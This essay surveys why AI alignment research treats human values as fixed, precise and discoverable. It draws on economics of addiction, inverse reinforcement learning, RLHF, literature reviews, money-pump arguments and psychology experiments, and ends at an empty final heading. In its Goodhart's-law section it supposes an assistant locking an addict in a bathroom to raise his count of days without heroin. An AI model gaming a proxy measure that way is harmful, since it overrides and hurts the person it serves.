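# Why alignment researchers treat human values as a fixed hidden target, and what could change that

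## What it means to treat human values as a fixed target

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Much of it starts from the fixed-target picture, in which a person has precise, stable values that exist before anyone measures them, and the AI's job is to discover them.

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner has used the example of a reluctant heroin addict to argue against treating human values as a fixed target. The man buys and uses heroin every few days, and says he wishes he could stop. Two observers can agree on all of that and still describe him differently. One might say he wants heroin, since he goes to such lengths to get it, while the other says he doesn't want it and suffers from a compulsion. The choice of description affects whether an AI assistant that runs his errands should order the drug or help him stay away from his dealer.

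Economists and philosophers were debating what an addict really wants long before anyone thought of building an AI assistant for him. Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, in the sense that the addict looks ahead and maximises on stable preferences. On this view, if he buys heroin, he wants it, all things considered. Gul and Pesendorfer (2004), in *Harmful Addiction*, contrast this with the view common among health professionals that addiction is a disease and the addict can no longer choose well for his "true" self. Other economists model him as a series of selves with different preferences, so he might want to quit on Monday and want a dose on Tuesday. Gul and Pesendorfer instead give him one consistent preference, which includes wanting temptation out of reach.

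These readings lead to different advice. In Becker and Murphy's model, restricting drugs can never make the addict better off. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a tax that raises the price but leaves the drug within reach makes him worse off, because he consumes less only by struggling harder to resist. A ban makes him better off if he would commit to taking none, given the chance.

Course notes from Pomona College lay out the terms the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used in 1971. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the craving not to move him to take it. His "wanton" addict craves it and has no view about the craving, and his willing addict is delighted with his condition. Alignment researchers use a broader term, meta-preference, for a preference about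 one's own preferences or about how others should interpret them, such as "Go by what I say when I'm sober."

The Pomona notes raise two doubts about treating the man's second-order desire as his real value. Someone brought up to be ashamed of dancing might be freer acting on the desire to dance than on the wish to be rid of it. And if second-order desires outrank first-order ones, it is hard to see why third-order desires shouldn't outrank second-order ones. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) lists equating addiction with authentic preference among the faults of preference-based models, and argues that the usual repairs bring in a judgement about human flourishing from outside the preferences.

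### The working vocabulary

Alignment researchers mostly describe wants with numbers. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If the addict's function gives 5 to an evening with heroin and 3 to an evening without, he prefers heroin. If the numbers were reversed, he would prefer to abstain. A reward function does the same for each state or action in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to get the largest total. A cleaning robot might earn one point for each sock it picks up and lose fifty for breaking a vase.

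Value learning means building an AI that learns what people want from their behaviour, words or judgments. The LessWrong entry *Value Learning* (2024) traces the proposal to Daniel Dewey, who suggested in 2011 that an agent should start with a pool of possible utility functions and a probability for each, instead of a single function. Suppose the addict's assistant gives a 70 per cent probability to "he does not want heroin" and 30 per cent to "he does". Pouring the drug away scores +10 if he does not want it and −5 if he does. The expected value is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 5 = 5.5, so the assistant pours it away. The assistant updates the probabilities as it gets more evidence.

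In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a reward function from observed behaviour. If a woman walks past one café every morning to reach another, the program infers that the farther café gives her more reward, which may be wrong if she is avoiding someone who works at the nearer one. Rohin Shah (2018), in *What is ambitious value learning?*, points out that much of this research aims to imitate people, which at best matches human performance. The ambitious version aims to learn a function that captures what humans care about, so that a more capable AI could use it to serve people better than they could serve themselves.

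Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train chatbots. People rate a model's outputs or say which of two they prefer. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers encode those preferences in a reward function and then adjust the model to produce output that scores highly on it. For example, a rater who prefers a polite refusal to a rude one moves the model a little towards politeness.

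Goodhart's law is the observation that when you optimise a proxy for what you want, the proxy tends to stop tracking it. A high score can then fail to reflect what people wanted. For example, the number of days without heroin is a fair measure of an addict's recovery until an assistant tries to maximise it, since the assistant could raise the number by locking him in the bathroom.

### Four claims inside the picture

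*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that AI researchers tacitly assume that preferences exist before action, stay much the same across contexts, and can be recovered by the right measurement. The paper rejects this picture, but a person could accept some of these assumptions and reject others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) makes a similar point about the broader preference-based approach to alignment, which it calls a cluster of views and not a unified theory. The fixed-target picture can be separated into four claims.

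| Claim | What it asserts about the addict | What someone who denies only this could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | He has a view on a new treatment before anyone mentions it | He forms a view when a doctor asks, and it is exact and lasting from then on |
| Precision | Some exact number of healthy months is worth one dose to him | He values health over heroin, with no exact rate of exchange |
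| Stability | What he values this year he will value in ten years | He has exact values today and different exact values later |
| Uniqueness | One set of values is correctly his | Two sets, each exact and lasting, describe him equally well |

The economists' quarrel shows how the claims separate. Models with many selves give every self an exact utility function, so they keep precision and drop uniqueness. Becker and Murphy keep all four, and the way they keep stability is instructive. In their model the man's satisfaction at any moment depends on three quantities: the drug he takes now (*c*), everything else he consumes (*y*), and a stock (*S*) left behind by past use. In its simplest form the stock grows with each dose and fades at a constant rate δ:

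utility now = *u*(*y*, *c*, *S*), with *S* changing at the rate *c* − δ*S*

As the stock *S* builds up, another dose can become more valuable to him, so he takes more. In the model, only *S* has changed. His preferences, given by the function *u*, are the same throughout, although to an onlooker they appear to have changed.

Someone who holds that values are stable can explain much apparent change by letting the utility function depend on a person's past, as Shah's can. But if any change of heart can count as a new input to an old function, it is hard to say what would show that the function itself had changed, and the claim of stability begins to lose content. This matters in practice for an assistant that plans years ahead. Heyman (2017) reports that dependence on illicit drugs typically ends after about four to six years, so an assistant that learned this man's wants in his worst year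 and held to them would probably end up acting on wants he no longer had.

A broader version of the uniqueness claim says that humanity as a whole has one correct set of values. Someone can believe that each individual has one but still reject the broader version.

### Unknown and indeterminate

The number of coins in a sealed jar is unknown, but someone could find it by opening the jar and counting. Other questions may have no answer to find, such as whether a man with a little hair left is bald. Counting his hairs wouldn't settle it, because the word "bald" has no cutoff at a particular number. The question is indeterminate, meaning that no further fact would settle it.

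With values, it can be hard to tell which kind of question one is facing. Gul and Pesendorfer give an example, worked through here with invented numbers. Suppose a dose of a drug brings a man 1 unit of pleasure today and 1.5 units of harm tomorrow. He discounts everything by a tenth for each day of delay, and also gives the whole future half weight. The dose is worth 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 0.33, to him, so he takes it. A planner who regards the half weight as a bias and removes it gets 1 − 0.9 × 1.5, or −0.35, and confiscates the drug.

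Now suppose the harm arrives today, together with the pleasure, and is only 0.675 units. Tomorrow's 1.5 units of harm counted for exactly that much in the man's earlier decision (0.5 × 0.9 × 1.5), so the dose is again worth about 0.33 to him. Nothing follows tomorrow. He takes the dose as before, but the same planner now approves.

Gul and Pesendorfer conclude that no experiment on the man's choices could distinguish the two cases. This is right if he decides each day only about that day's dose, but their formulas give different predictions once he can decide today about tomorrow's dose. If the harm comes late, tomorrow's dose is worth about −0.16 to him today, and he would lock it away. If the harm comes at once, that dose is worth about +0.15, and he would keep it. On these formulas, offering him a locked box would show which case applies.

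The lesson doesn't apply to every question about him. Suppose he locks the box at noon and breaks it open at midnight, and researchers have recorded everything he did and said and everything his brain did in between. Someone may still ask which of the two acts showed what he really wanted. If both answers are consistent with all the facts, the question is indeterminate, and more data about him won't help. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) makes this type of claim about agency in general, that there is "no observer-independent fact of the matter" about whether a system is an agent.

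Participants in the discussion under Shah's post consider an intermediate case, in which someone's considered goals would depend on which of two convincing arguments they heard first. That person will eventually settle on goals, but the facts about them today may not determine which ones.

What an AI should do depends on whether the addict's values are unknown or indeterminate. If they are unknown, Dewey's scheme makes sense, because the 70 per cent is the chance that one description is right, and the assistant should look for evidence that would raise or lower it. If they are indeterminate, it is unclear what the 70 per cent is a probability of. Somebody has to decide how to interpret the man, and it matters who decides and whether he gets a say.

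### Believing the picture and using it

A researcher can write down a fixed utility function for a person without thinking that people have one, just as physicists calculate with frictionless slopes without expecting to find any. Shah openly does something like this. He considers an AI that maximises an explicit utility function, says he will "simply assume it by fiat and see where it takes us", and tells a commenter that he plans to argue that ambitious value learning is difficult and probably the wrong aim. Kanwal and Tran reject the assumption as a description of people but grant that it makes formal modelling possible.

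The number of papers that contain a fixed utility function is therefore weak evidence of what their authors believe. Researchers can also start out using a simplification and come to believe it. Smart and colleagues argue that this has happened in alignment, where researchers now mistake their idealisations of human values for real phenomena. A possible sign of this mistake is that, when the model fails, a researcher blames the measurement and looks for a better way to measure the true values, instead of asking whether the model was ever meant to cover that case.

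### Misconceptions and conceptual change

If some researchers believe the picture because it feels obvious, then education research is relevant, since it has spent decades studying ideas that feel obvious and resist teaching. For example, when a ball is thrown straight up, gravity is the only force on it after it leaves the hand (ignoring air). Many students say instead that the hand gave the ball an upward force, which gradually dies away until gravity takes over. *A History of Conceptual Change Research* (diSessa, 2014) uses this example to explain the field's central finding, that students often arrive with working ideas of their own. *Misconceptions Reconceived* (Smith, diSessa and Roschelle, 1994) defines a misconception as a student's conception that produces a systematic pattern of errors. Conceptual change is learning that has to replace or override such an idea, whereas ordinary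 learning only adds facts. According to an influential 1982 account by Posner and colleagues, it requires the learner to be dissatisfied with the old idea and to find the new one intelligible, plausible and fruitful.

Researchers in the field disagree about the word "misconception". Smith and colleagues accept the evidence that such ideas are widespread and hard to change, but object to treating them as plain mistakes to be removed, because learners have nothing else to build on. diSessa notes that the upward "force" the student describes as dying away is close to what physicists call momentum. A more basic problem is that the word implies a known correct answer. *Mapping lower secondary school students' conceptions* (2024) gives a common definition, that a misconception differs from what is known to be scientifically correct, and then switches to "alternative conception" because the older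 term has become problematic. Everyone agrees on the physics of the thrown ball, but there is no agreed theory of human values to check answers against, and whether people have fixed values is itself disputed. Calling the fixed-target picture a misconception takes a side in that dispute, whereas calling it an "intuition" or "assumption" leaves open the possibility that it is correct.

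## How alignment papers describe human values, and where the description came from

A review by Smart and colleagues, published in August 2026, gives some evidence of how common the fixed-target picture is among alignment researchers. The reviewers started from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each. The earliest, by Christiano and colleagues (2017), is about training programs from human preferences. Two more, from the AI company Anthropic, are about helpful and harmless assistants, and the fourth is OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. The reviewers collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four, discarded those that used the term "value alignment" only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the review's co-authors read each paper and answered 13 questions about it.

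| What the annotators recorded | Share of papers | How often annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not name whose values it means | 91% | 80.1% | 0.302 |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% | 88.8% | 0.541 |
| Uses utility maximisation | 87% | 84.2% | 0.365 |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% | 85.5% | 0.467 |
| Does not define or describe values | 79% | 75.1% | 0.221 |
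| Treats values as static | 53% | 51.0% | 0.133 |

Kappa measures agreement between two annotators after correcting for chance, where 1 means they always agreed and 0 means they agreed no more often than chance would predict. The annotators usually agreed about whether a paper treats values as measurable or uses preferences in their place, but they did little better than chance on whether it treats values as static. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85 per cent, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70 per cent.

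The question about change was also worded so that annotators had to count a paper as static if values don't change in it or if it doesn't explain how they change. A paper that compares two ways of training a chatbot on one batch of ratings has no reason to discuss how values change, so it would probably count as static whatever its authors thought. Annotators could also mark the question as not applicable, so the other 47 per cent of papers don't necessarily treat values as changing.

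All four starting papers belong to the tradition of training models on human preferences, and researchers who cite them often do the same kind of work. The finding that 82 per cent use preferences in place of values therefore probably overstates how common this is in alignment research as a whole. Smart and colleagues concede a similar problem with the 87 per cent figure, since utility maximisation is an inherent part of RLHF.

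None of the review's 13 questions asks whether a person's values exist before someone measures them, so it offers no direct evidence on that part of the fixed-target picture. Smart and colleagues nevertheless conclude that adopting the economic framework commits a researcher to believing that values are individual, rational and static, and that they maximise a utility function. Some papers in their sample suggest otherwise, because they work with a fixed target while acknowledging its limits. OpenAI's 2022 paper describes its method as matching the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". Liu and colleagues (2023) treat values as static while recognising that they evolve.

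### A second review with a different sample

For *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2026; preprint 2025), McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues searched a publications database for computer-science papers on value alignment up to November 2023 and added others from bibliographies. They analysed the abstracts, introductions and conclusions of 172 papers and coded 85 of those in full. A single coder sorted passages into themes, so the review has no agreement rates and few percentages to compare with those of Smart and colleagues.

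McKinlay and colleagues found that alignment researchers use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably, and that many methods are based on utility functions. *Position* (2024), another review of alignment research, reports the same loose usage. Gabriel had already warned in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that desires, values and intentions differ in ways that matter. For example, a reluctant heroin addict might tell his assistant to fetch a dose, crave the dose, and value his health. An assistant aligned with his instructions would behave differently from one aligned with his values.

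McKinlay and colleagues, though, describe a field that looks less committed to a static target. Changing values came up often enough to form their own category, which spans several timescales. A care robot may need to switch priorities as it moves from a patient's room to a room full of relatives. A social media user who wanted entertainment last year may now want to spend less time scrolling. Over centuries, people have kept the idea of honour but stopped duelling for it. However, the category shows only that papers discuss changing values, and a paper can do so in its introduction and still train its model on a fixed set of ratings.

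The samples also differ by design. McKinlay and colleagues accepted only papers that tried to define value alignment and discussed its difficulties, which would favour authors who had thought about what values are. Smart and colleagues drew their sample from people who cite RLHF papers. Neither sample represents the whole field.

McKinlay and colleagues also found that most of the papers they studied took their account of values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. As Smart and colleagues summarise it, his theory holds that people everywhere share a fixed set of basic values, which tend to stay the same through adult life. So a researcher could come to believe that values are stable without reading any economics. Schwartz's theory gives less support to the idea that values are precise, because it only ranks broad categories such as security and self-direction by importance. The idea of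 assigning a number to every outcome comes from another source.

### From gambles to chatbots

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can represent someone's preferences among gambles. Their theorem, in its usual modern form, has four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
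- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B falls between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the person prefers.

If all four hold, there is a function *u* such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

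expected utility = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …

Suppose a woman prefers a week by the sea to a week in the mountains, and a week in the mountains to a week at home. We assign the sea a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. We then offer her a choice between the mountains for certain and a gamble that sends her to the sea with probability *p* and otherwise leaves her at home. If she is indifferent when *p* is 0.7, the mountains have a utility of 0.7. She would therefore choose the mountains over a coin toss between the sea and home, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

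This theorem assumes two of the four claims in the fixed-target picture. Completeness requires that she already has a view on every pair of gambles, and continuity requires that her view is exact enough to give 0.7 rather than "somewhere around two thirds". The theorem doesn't assume stability, because its conditions concern her preferences at one time. The function is unique only up to a choice of scale, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

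Economists also needed a way to learn people's preferences without asking them. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to work from what people buy. If a shopper buys tea when she could have afforded coffee, she reveals a preference for tea, and if she is consistent she won't buy coffee on another day when she could afford the tea. Samuelson hoped to free economics from unobservable mental quantities. In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker urged economists to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and to explain differences in behaviour by prices and incomes. They were recommending a method for economics, and it assumes much more than Samuelson's rule. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* observes, AI researchers who learn preferences from behaviour often take this tradition for granted.

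Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell turned the inference into a computing problem in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). Their program receives a description of an environment and of an agent's behaviour in it, and searches for a reward function that would make the behaviour optimal. They recognised that many reward functions fit. If every state earns zero, for example, any behaviour is optimal. To choose among the candidates, they favoured rewards that made the observed actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin, and penalised large rewards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the utility function to summarise preferences that a person already had, whereas Ng and Russell treated the reward function as something hidden behind the behaviour, which a program could try to recover.

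Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, explains in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* why this appealed to alignment researchers. Until about a decade ago, she says, they pretended that someone could write down a perfect reward function. She worried about a robot sent to clean a room containing a carefully built house of cards. Nobody would think to tell the robot to leave the cards standing, so it would have to learn that people care about them.

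Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell gave the idea its best-known form in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ (theta) that stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. As in Dewey's scheme, the robot assigns probabilities to the possible values of θ and updates them by watching what the human does.

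Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) gives an example in which a paperclip is worth between $0 and $1 to Harriet, and a staple is worth the rest of the dollar. She goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 52 cents to her and a staple 48. If she makes the most valuable pair, two paperclips worth $1.04, the robot concludes that she prefers paperclips and makes 90, worth $46.80, for a total of $47.84. But if both understand that making one of each means she values them about equally, she can do that and the robot will make 50 of each, worth $50. Her own pair is then worth $1, 4 cents less than two paperclips, but the total is $51.

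This is almost exactly the fixed-target picture, since θ has an exact value before the game starts and keeps it until the end. Harriet knows that value, so although she might act oddly to teach the robot, she never has to work out what a paperclip is worth to her. This assumption makes the game solvable, and the approach improved on a robot that treats its written instructions as final. But the assumption also rules out the case in which Harriet has no idea what she wants.

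McKinlay and colleagues describe RLHF as something that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning evolved into. Dragan's recollections suggest something closer to siblings, as she remembers one of her students at Berkeley doing an early version of RLHF and another working on the cooperative game. In Christiano and colleagues' 2017 version, people watch two short clips of a program's behaviour and say which is better. With about 900 such comparisons, the researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The method assumes that each clip has a score *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring clip A depends on the gap between the scores:

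probability of preferring A = *e*^*r*(A) / (*e*^*r*(A) + *e*^*r*(B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that a rater prefers A. When 73 of 100 raters choose A, voting once each, all 100 might be wavering, or 73 might firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B. The formula gives the same one-point gap either way. Developers who pool ratings this way treat disagreement as noise around a shared score, at least in training. Poddar and colleagues (2024), whose paper is in Smart and colleagues' sample, object that people's preferences depend on a hidden context that a single utility function leaves out.

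Dragan now worries about a different problem. A modern language model can work out that the owner of the house probably cares about the cards. The difficulty, she says, is making the model optimise for what it has worked out, and models still reverse some of their moral answers when the user rewords the question.

### The money-pump argument

The history so far suggests that researchers treat human values as a fixed target mainly for convenience. But some also argue that any sufficiently capable agent will end up with a utility function. An agent without one can be led to lose money for nothing, they argue, so a capable agent would have reason to adopt one. Steve Omohundro applied this argument to self-improving AI systems in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

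Suppose an agent prefers coffee to tea, juice to coffee, and tea to juice, and will pay 10p to swap a drink for one it prefers. It starts with tea, and a trader swaps it to coffee, then juice, then back to tea, charging 10p each time. The agent has the drink it started with but is 30p poorer, and after a hundred rounds it has lost £30. An agent with transitive preferences can't fall into this trap. Defenders of the argument have built similar traps, known as money pumps, for violations of the other three conditions. If an agent can avoid all of them only by meeting all four conditions, then the preferences of any agent that avoids them can be represented by a utility function, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

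One objection is that an agent with some foresight would expect the later swaps and turn down the first one. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson answered this in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) with money pumps designed to exploit agents that look ahead.

Completeness is harder to defend. Suppose a musician has a violin and £10. She has no preference between the violin and a cello, and adding £10 to either wouldn't give her one. She might trade the violin and the £10 for the cello, then trade the cello for the violin alone, and lose £10. But Elliott Thornley pointed out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that she can avoid this by never choosing something she ranks below an option she has already turned down. After the first trade, she would refuse the violin alone and keep the cello. She avoids the loss even though she still has no exact rate of exchange between violins and cellos. John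 Wentworth and David Lorell replied that such agents could often gain by agreeing on their trades in advance, which would tend to fill in the missing preferences. That gives an agent a reason to make its preferences more complete, but it doesn't show that the musician's preferences were already complete.

Rohin Shah raised a different problem in 2018. If utility can depend on an agent's whole history, any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that twitches at random maximises a function that gives 1 to exactly the twitches it makes and 0 to everything else. Using the argument to predict an agent's behaviour therefore requires further assumptions about what the agent cares about, such as money or drinks.

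The argument fits future machines better than it fits people. Even if every step works, it shows only how an agent would have to choose to avoid certain losses, and people may accept those losses. It also doesn't determine which utility function a person with inconsistent preferences should have. The tea drinker could break the cycle by reversing any one of three preferences, and each reversal gives a different ranking. The argument doesn't support stable values either, because someone who liked tea at twenty, coffee at forty and juice at sixty hasn't been money-pumped. Researchers who rely on it to explain why an AI system should have a utility function need another reason to attribute one to its user.

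Many people who train models have probably never encountered the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that most respondents were unfamiliar with basic theoretical ideas in AI safety, such as instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek similar means. An engineer who fits a reward model because the standard method requires one may treat values as a fixed target more out of habit than because they reasoned their way to that view.

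### Vague on purpose

Some researchers have another reason for leaving "human values" undefined. *The ambiguity of "human values" is a feature, not a bug*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that newcomers to alignment want to jump straight to which values an AI should have. The commenter compares them to a committee planning a nuclear power station that spends its time on the colour of the bike shed, because everyone feels qualified to discuss it. The commenter thinks the hard part is learning how minds work and how to point one reliably at anything. Naming a specific target invites objections such as "what if there is no utility function?", so the commenter prefers a term that doesn't commit anyone to a particular definition.

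In the replies, one reader complained that people won't realise the ambiguity is deliberate, and suggested "alignment target" or "developer's goal" instead. The commenter partly agreed, but wanted a placeholder for something they couldn't yet describe, and avoided "preferences" because it already has a mathematical meaning. Another reader doubted that anyone could be much clearer yet. A man who wants to go to the shop may only want the food he thinks it sells. If he finds the shop closed, what he "wants" changes without any change in his deeper wants.

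This offers an innocent explanation for the 79 per cent of papers that don't define values. It does less to explain the 82 per cent that use preferences in their place, since a writer who wanted to stay noncommittal would avoid that word, as the commenter does. It also assumes that the aiming can be separated from the target. If people's values are indeterminate, or if asking about them changes them, the design of the aiming system will depend on what kind of target it has. McKinlay and colleagues make a related complaint, that splitting the technical problem from the choice of values hides how they affect each other.

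Introductory courses often make the same split. In *What is AI Alignment?*, a reading from the training organisation BlueDot Impact, Jones defines alignment as getting AI systems to try to do what their creators intend. The reading treats the question of which intentions would be good as a separate problem, which it calls "moral philosophy". According to its *Technical AI Safety* page, BlueDot Impact has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, so this definition could reach many newcomers. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), a reading group at MIT, likewise covers the gap between the goals people intend and the goals they manage to specify. A student could conclude that the intention is clear and only the specification is faulty, although neither description states this.

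University courses stay closer to the mathematics. UMass's *CS 690S* (2026) aims to align AI with "human values and desires", and spends three sessions on versions of inverse reinforcement learning before it reaches RLHF. A session called "Models of human preference" follows the first one on RLHF. The course explicitly declines to adopt a particular definition of alignment. The AI Safety Book, a textbook from the Center for AI Safety, covers the dispute more openly. It describes three accounts of wellbeing, as satisfied preferences, as pleasure minus pain, and as a list of objective goods, and reports that some philosophers think people's preferences can be mistaken. Newcomers therefore encounter several accounts of human values, and we can't learn from a syllabus which one they remember.

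### What researchers believe

No survey seems to have asked alignment researchers whether they believe human values are a fixed target. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024) reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers on their personalities, their politics, the promise of various research directions and whether the field is on track. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* (2026) reports polls of 14 researchers and a larger group of forum users. The closest statement in CaML's poll was "alignment to specific values is underrated in research relative to control", which someone could agree with whether they think values are fixed, changing or partly made up on the spot. CaML's panel also leaned heavily towards researchers who work on animal welfare and extreme suffering, so it would be a poor guide to the field even if it had been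 asked about fixed values.

For now, papers are the best evidence of what alignment researchers believe about human values, although an author can model values as a fixed target without believing they are one, as Shah does. A discussion section can help show whether the author believes it, if the author says there what the model leaves out.

Alignment researchers' impressions of their own field can be wrong. AE Studio also asked them to predict their colleagues' views. They predicted that the field generally expected artificial general intelligence within five years and saw safety research as incompatible with work on making AI more capable, but most of their colleagues disagreed on both points. A researcher who is sure that everyone in alignment assumes fixed values, or that nobody does, could be making the same kind of mistake.

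## Psychological experiments on why the picture feels natural

The utility function came to alignment from economics, but a researcher might find the fixed-target picture obvious without having studied economics. Charlie Steiner rejects the picture but still finds it intuitive. In *Goodhart: Endgame* he calls the assumption that there is a unique fact about what we want at any moment "so convenient as to be almost inescapable", and he describes the idea of one set of True Values as a "raw intuition". Steiner is reporting only his own intuitions, but psychologists have tested infants and members of the public for related habits of thought.

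### Reading wants from effort

People who see a woman walk past one café every morning to reach another will probably conclude that she prefers the farther one. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call this kind of reasoning the naive utility calculus. On their account, people assume that others choose the action with the highest utility, where

utility = reward of reaching the goal − cost of getting there

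and then work backwards from the action to the reward. If she would make an extra walk that costs her 3 units of effort but not one that costs her 5, the farther café is worth between 3 and 5 units more to her than the nearer one.

Shari Liu and colleagues tested whether ten-month-olds reason this way in three experiments with 80 infants, published in 2017. The infants watched an animated character go after two targets. It would jump a low wall but not a medium one to reach the first target, and a medium wall but not a high one to reach the second. Other versions used wider gaps or, as *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* mentions, steeper hills. The researchers then made both targets equally easy to reach. The infants looked longer when the character chose the first target, and researchers take longer looking as a sign of surprise. If jumping the three walls takes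 1, 3 and 5 units of effort, the first target is worth between 1 and 3 units to the character and the second between 3 and 5, so the character should choose the second.

*Toddlers Prefer Agents* also describes earlier signs of the same reasoning. Three-month-old infants look longer when a character takes a roundabout path to its goal than when it goes straight there. According to *Dangerous Ground*, one-year-olds also seem to understand danger as something people weigh against a goal. The paper gives the example of a parent who runs along a cliff edge after a child. We infer that the parent accepts the danger because they value the child's safety so highly.

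This research bears mainly on the claims of existence and uniqueness. Inferring what someone wants from their effort requires assuming that the want existed before the effort and that the goal has a single value to that person. Inverse reinforcement learning makes the same inference, which may be part of why it seems a sensible way to learn what people value. The infants, however, only had to work out which target the character liked more and expect that preference to last a few minutes, which doesn't require anything as exact as a utility function.

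It is also unclear how much of the calculus the infants do and how much is only in the psychologists' model of them. Liu and colleagues used utility theory to model what the infants expected, but an infant with a cruder rule, such as "it likes what it works hardest for", would look longer at the same scene. *Better Together*, a study of whether 14-month-olds apply these calculations to joint action, makes a related distinction by using "expect" for what the infants do and reserving "prefer" for a hypothetical mental state that observers presumably assign to the characters.

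The method works well on simple cases, and a defender of the fixed-target picture can fairly say that people rely on it because it predicts what others will do. But the characters in these films never regret their efforts, whereas a reluctant heroin addict does. Judged by his efforts, the addict wants heroin very much, yet many people would say that he doesn't *really* want it.

### The good person underneath

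In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe studied what people think someone is "really" like by asking them about a person who changes. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated two of their experiments with 803 Americans; the originals had 130 and 201 participants. In the first, each participant read twelve short descriptions of a person who used to do one thing and now does another. Four of the changes were for the better, four for the worse, and four neutral, such as a change of preference between cats and dogs. Participants then said whether the change came from the person's "true self" (the deepest part of their being), their "surface self" (things they had learned from others), or neither.

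Participants attributed an average of 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, compared with 2.14 of the four bad changes and 1.46 of the neutral ones. The effect explained about half as much of the variation as in the original experiment. Each participant saw either the good or the bad version of a change. The counts for each topic are as follows.

| Topic of the change | Credited the true self with the good change | Credited the true self with the bad change |
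|---|---|---|
| Police officer | 79% | 50% |
| Business practices | 78% | 51% |
| Terrorism | 77% | 46% |
| Parent | 72% | 63% |
| Ethnic minorities | 66% | 56% |
| Alcoholism | 65% | 35% |
| Romantic partner | 63% | 68% |
| Boss | 44% | 59% |

The alcoholism row is the closest to the addict's case. Most people thought that someone who gave up drinking was showing their true self, and far fewer thought so of someone who took it up. Lee and Feldman name the romantic partner as the exception to this pattern, but the boss is a clearer one, because significantly more people saw the true self in the boss's change for the worse than in the change for the better. The experiment supports a tendency to see the true self as good, but participants also attributed just over half of the bad changes overall to the true self.

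The second experiment asked about political changes, such as from sexist to egalitarian or from unpatriotic to patriotic. Liberals rated the liberal changes an average of 6.11 out of 9 as expressions of the true self, and the conservative changes 4.89. Conservatives rated the liberal changes 5.57 and the conservative changes 6.63. Both groups tended to see their own politics in a stranger's true self. If a developer asked raters what a user "really" wants, the answers might reflect a good deal of the raters' own morality.

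These questions are somewhat leading. In the political questions, people rated how far they agreed that "there was always something deep within them" calling the person to change, and most of the average answers fell near the middle of the scale. In the first experiment people could reject both selves, but only about 2 per cent did so for the good version of the alcoholism story and 5 per cent for the bad one. Still, choosing between two selves offered by a questionnaire is weaker evidence than mentioning a true self unprompted.

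Other researchers have found similar results by different methods. Lee and Feldman cite work by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, who found that people in different cultures, and people with a low opinion of humanity, consistently tend to see the true self as good. Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols found that people regard morality as an essential part of who someone is. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* applies the idea to drugs. In its experiments, people judged how much a character had changed as a person. Their judgments depended far more on whether the change was morally good or bad than on whether he was starting or stopping a drug.

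Belief in a true self supports the idea that each of us has one correct set of values and that it is hidden. It can also let people explain away evidence that values change. If a man gives up heroin at forty, his friends can say that he has finally become himself, and treat his twenty years of use as a departure from values he had all along. Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Personality traits are less stable than people think* that people may see self-help as uncovering who they always were. Like the stock of past use in Becker and Murphy's model, the friends' story explains a change in behaviour without a change in underlying values.

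While the addict is still using, the habit of judging by effort implies that he wants the heroin, and the habit of judging by a supposed true self implies that he doesn't. Someone who switches between these answers may still feel each time that there is one right answer, which could be why people find it so hard to take seriously the possibility that the question has no definite answer.

### Expecting to stay the same

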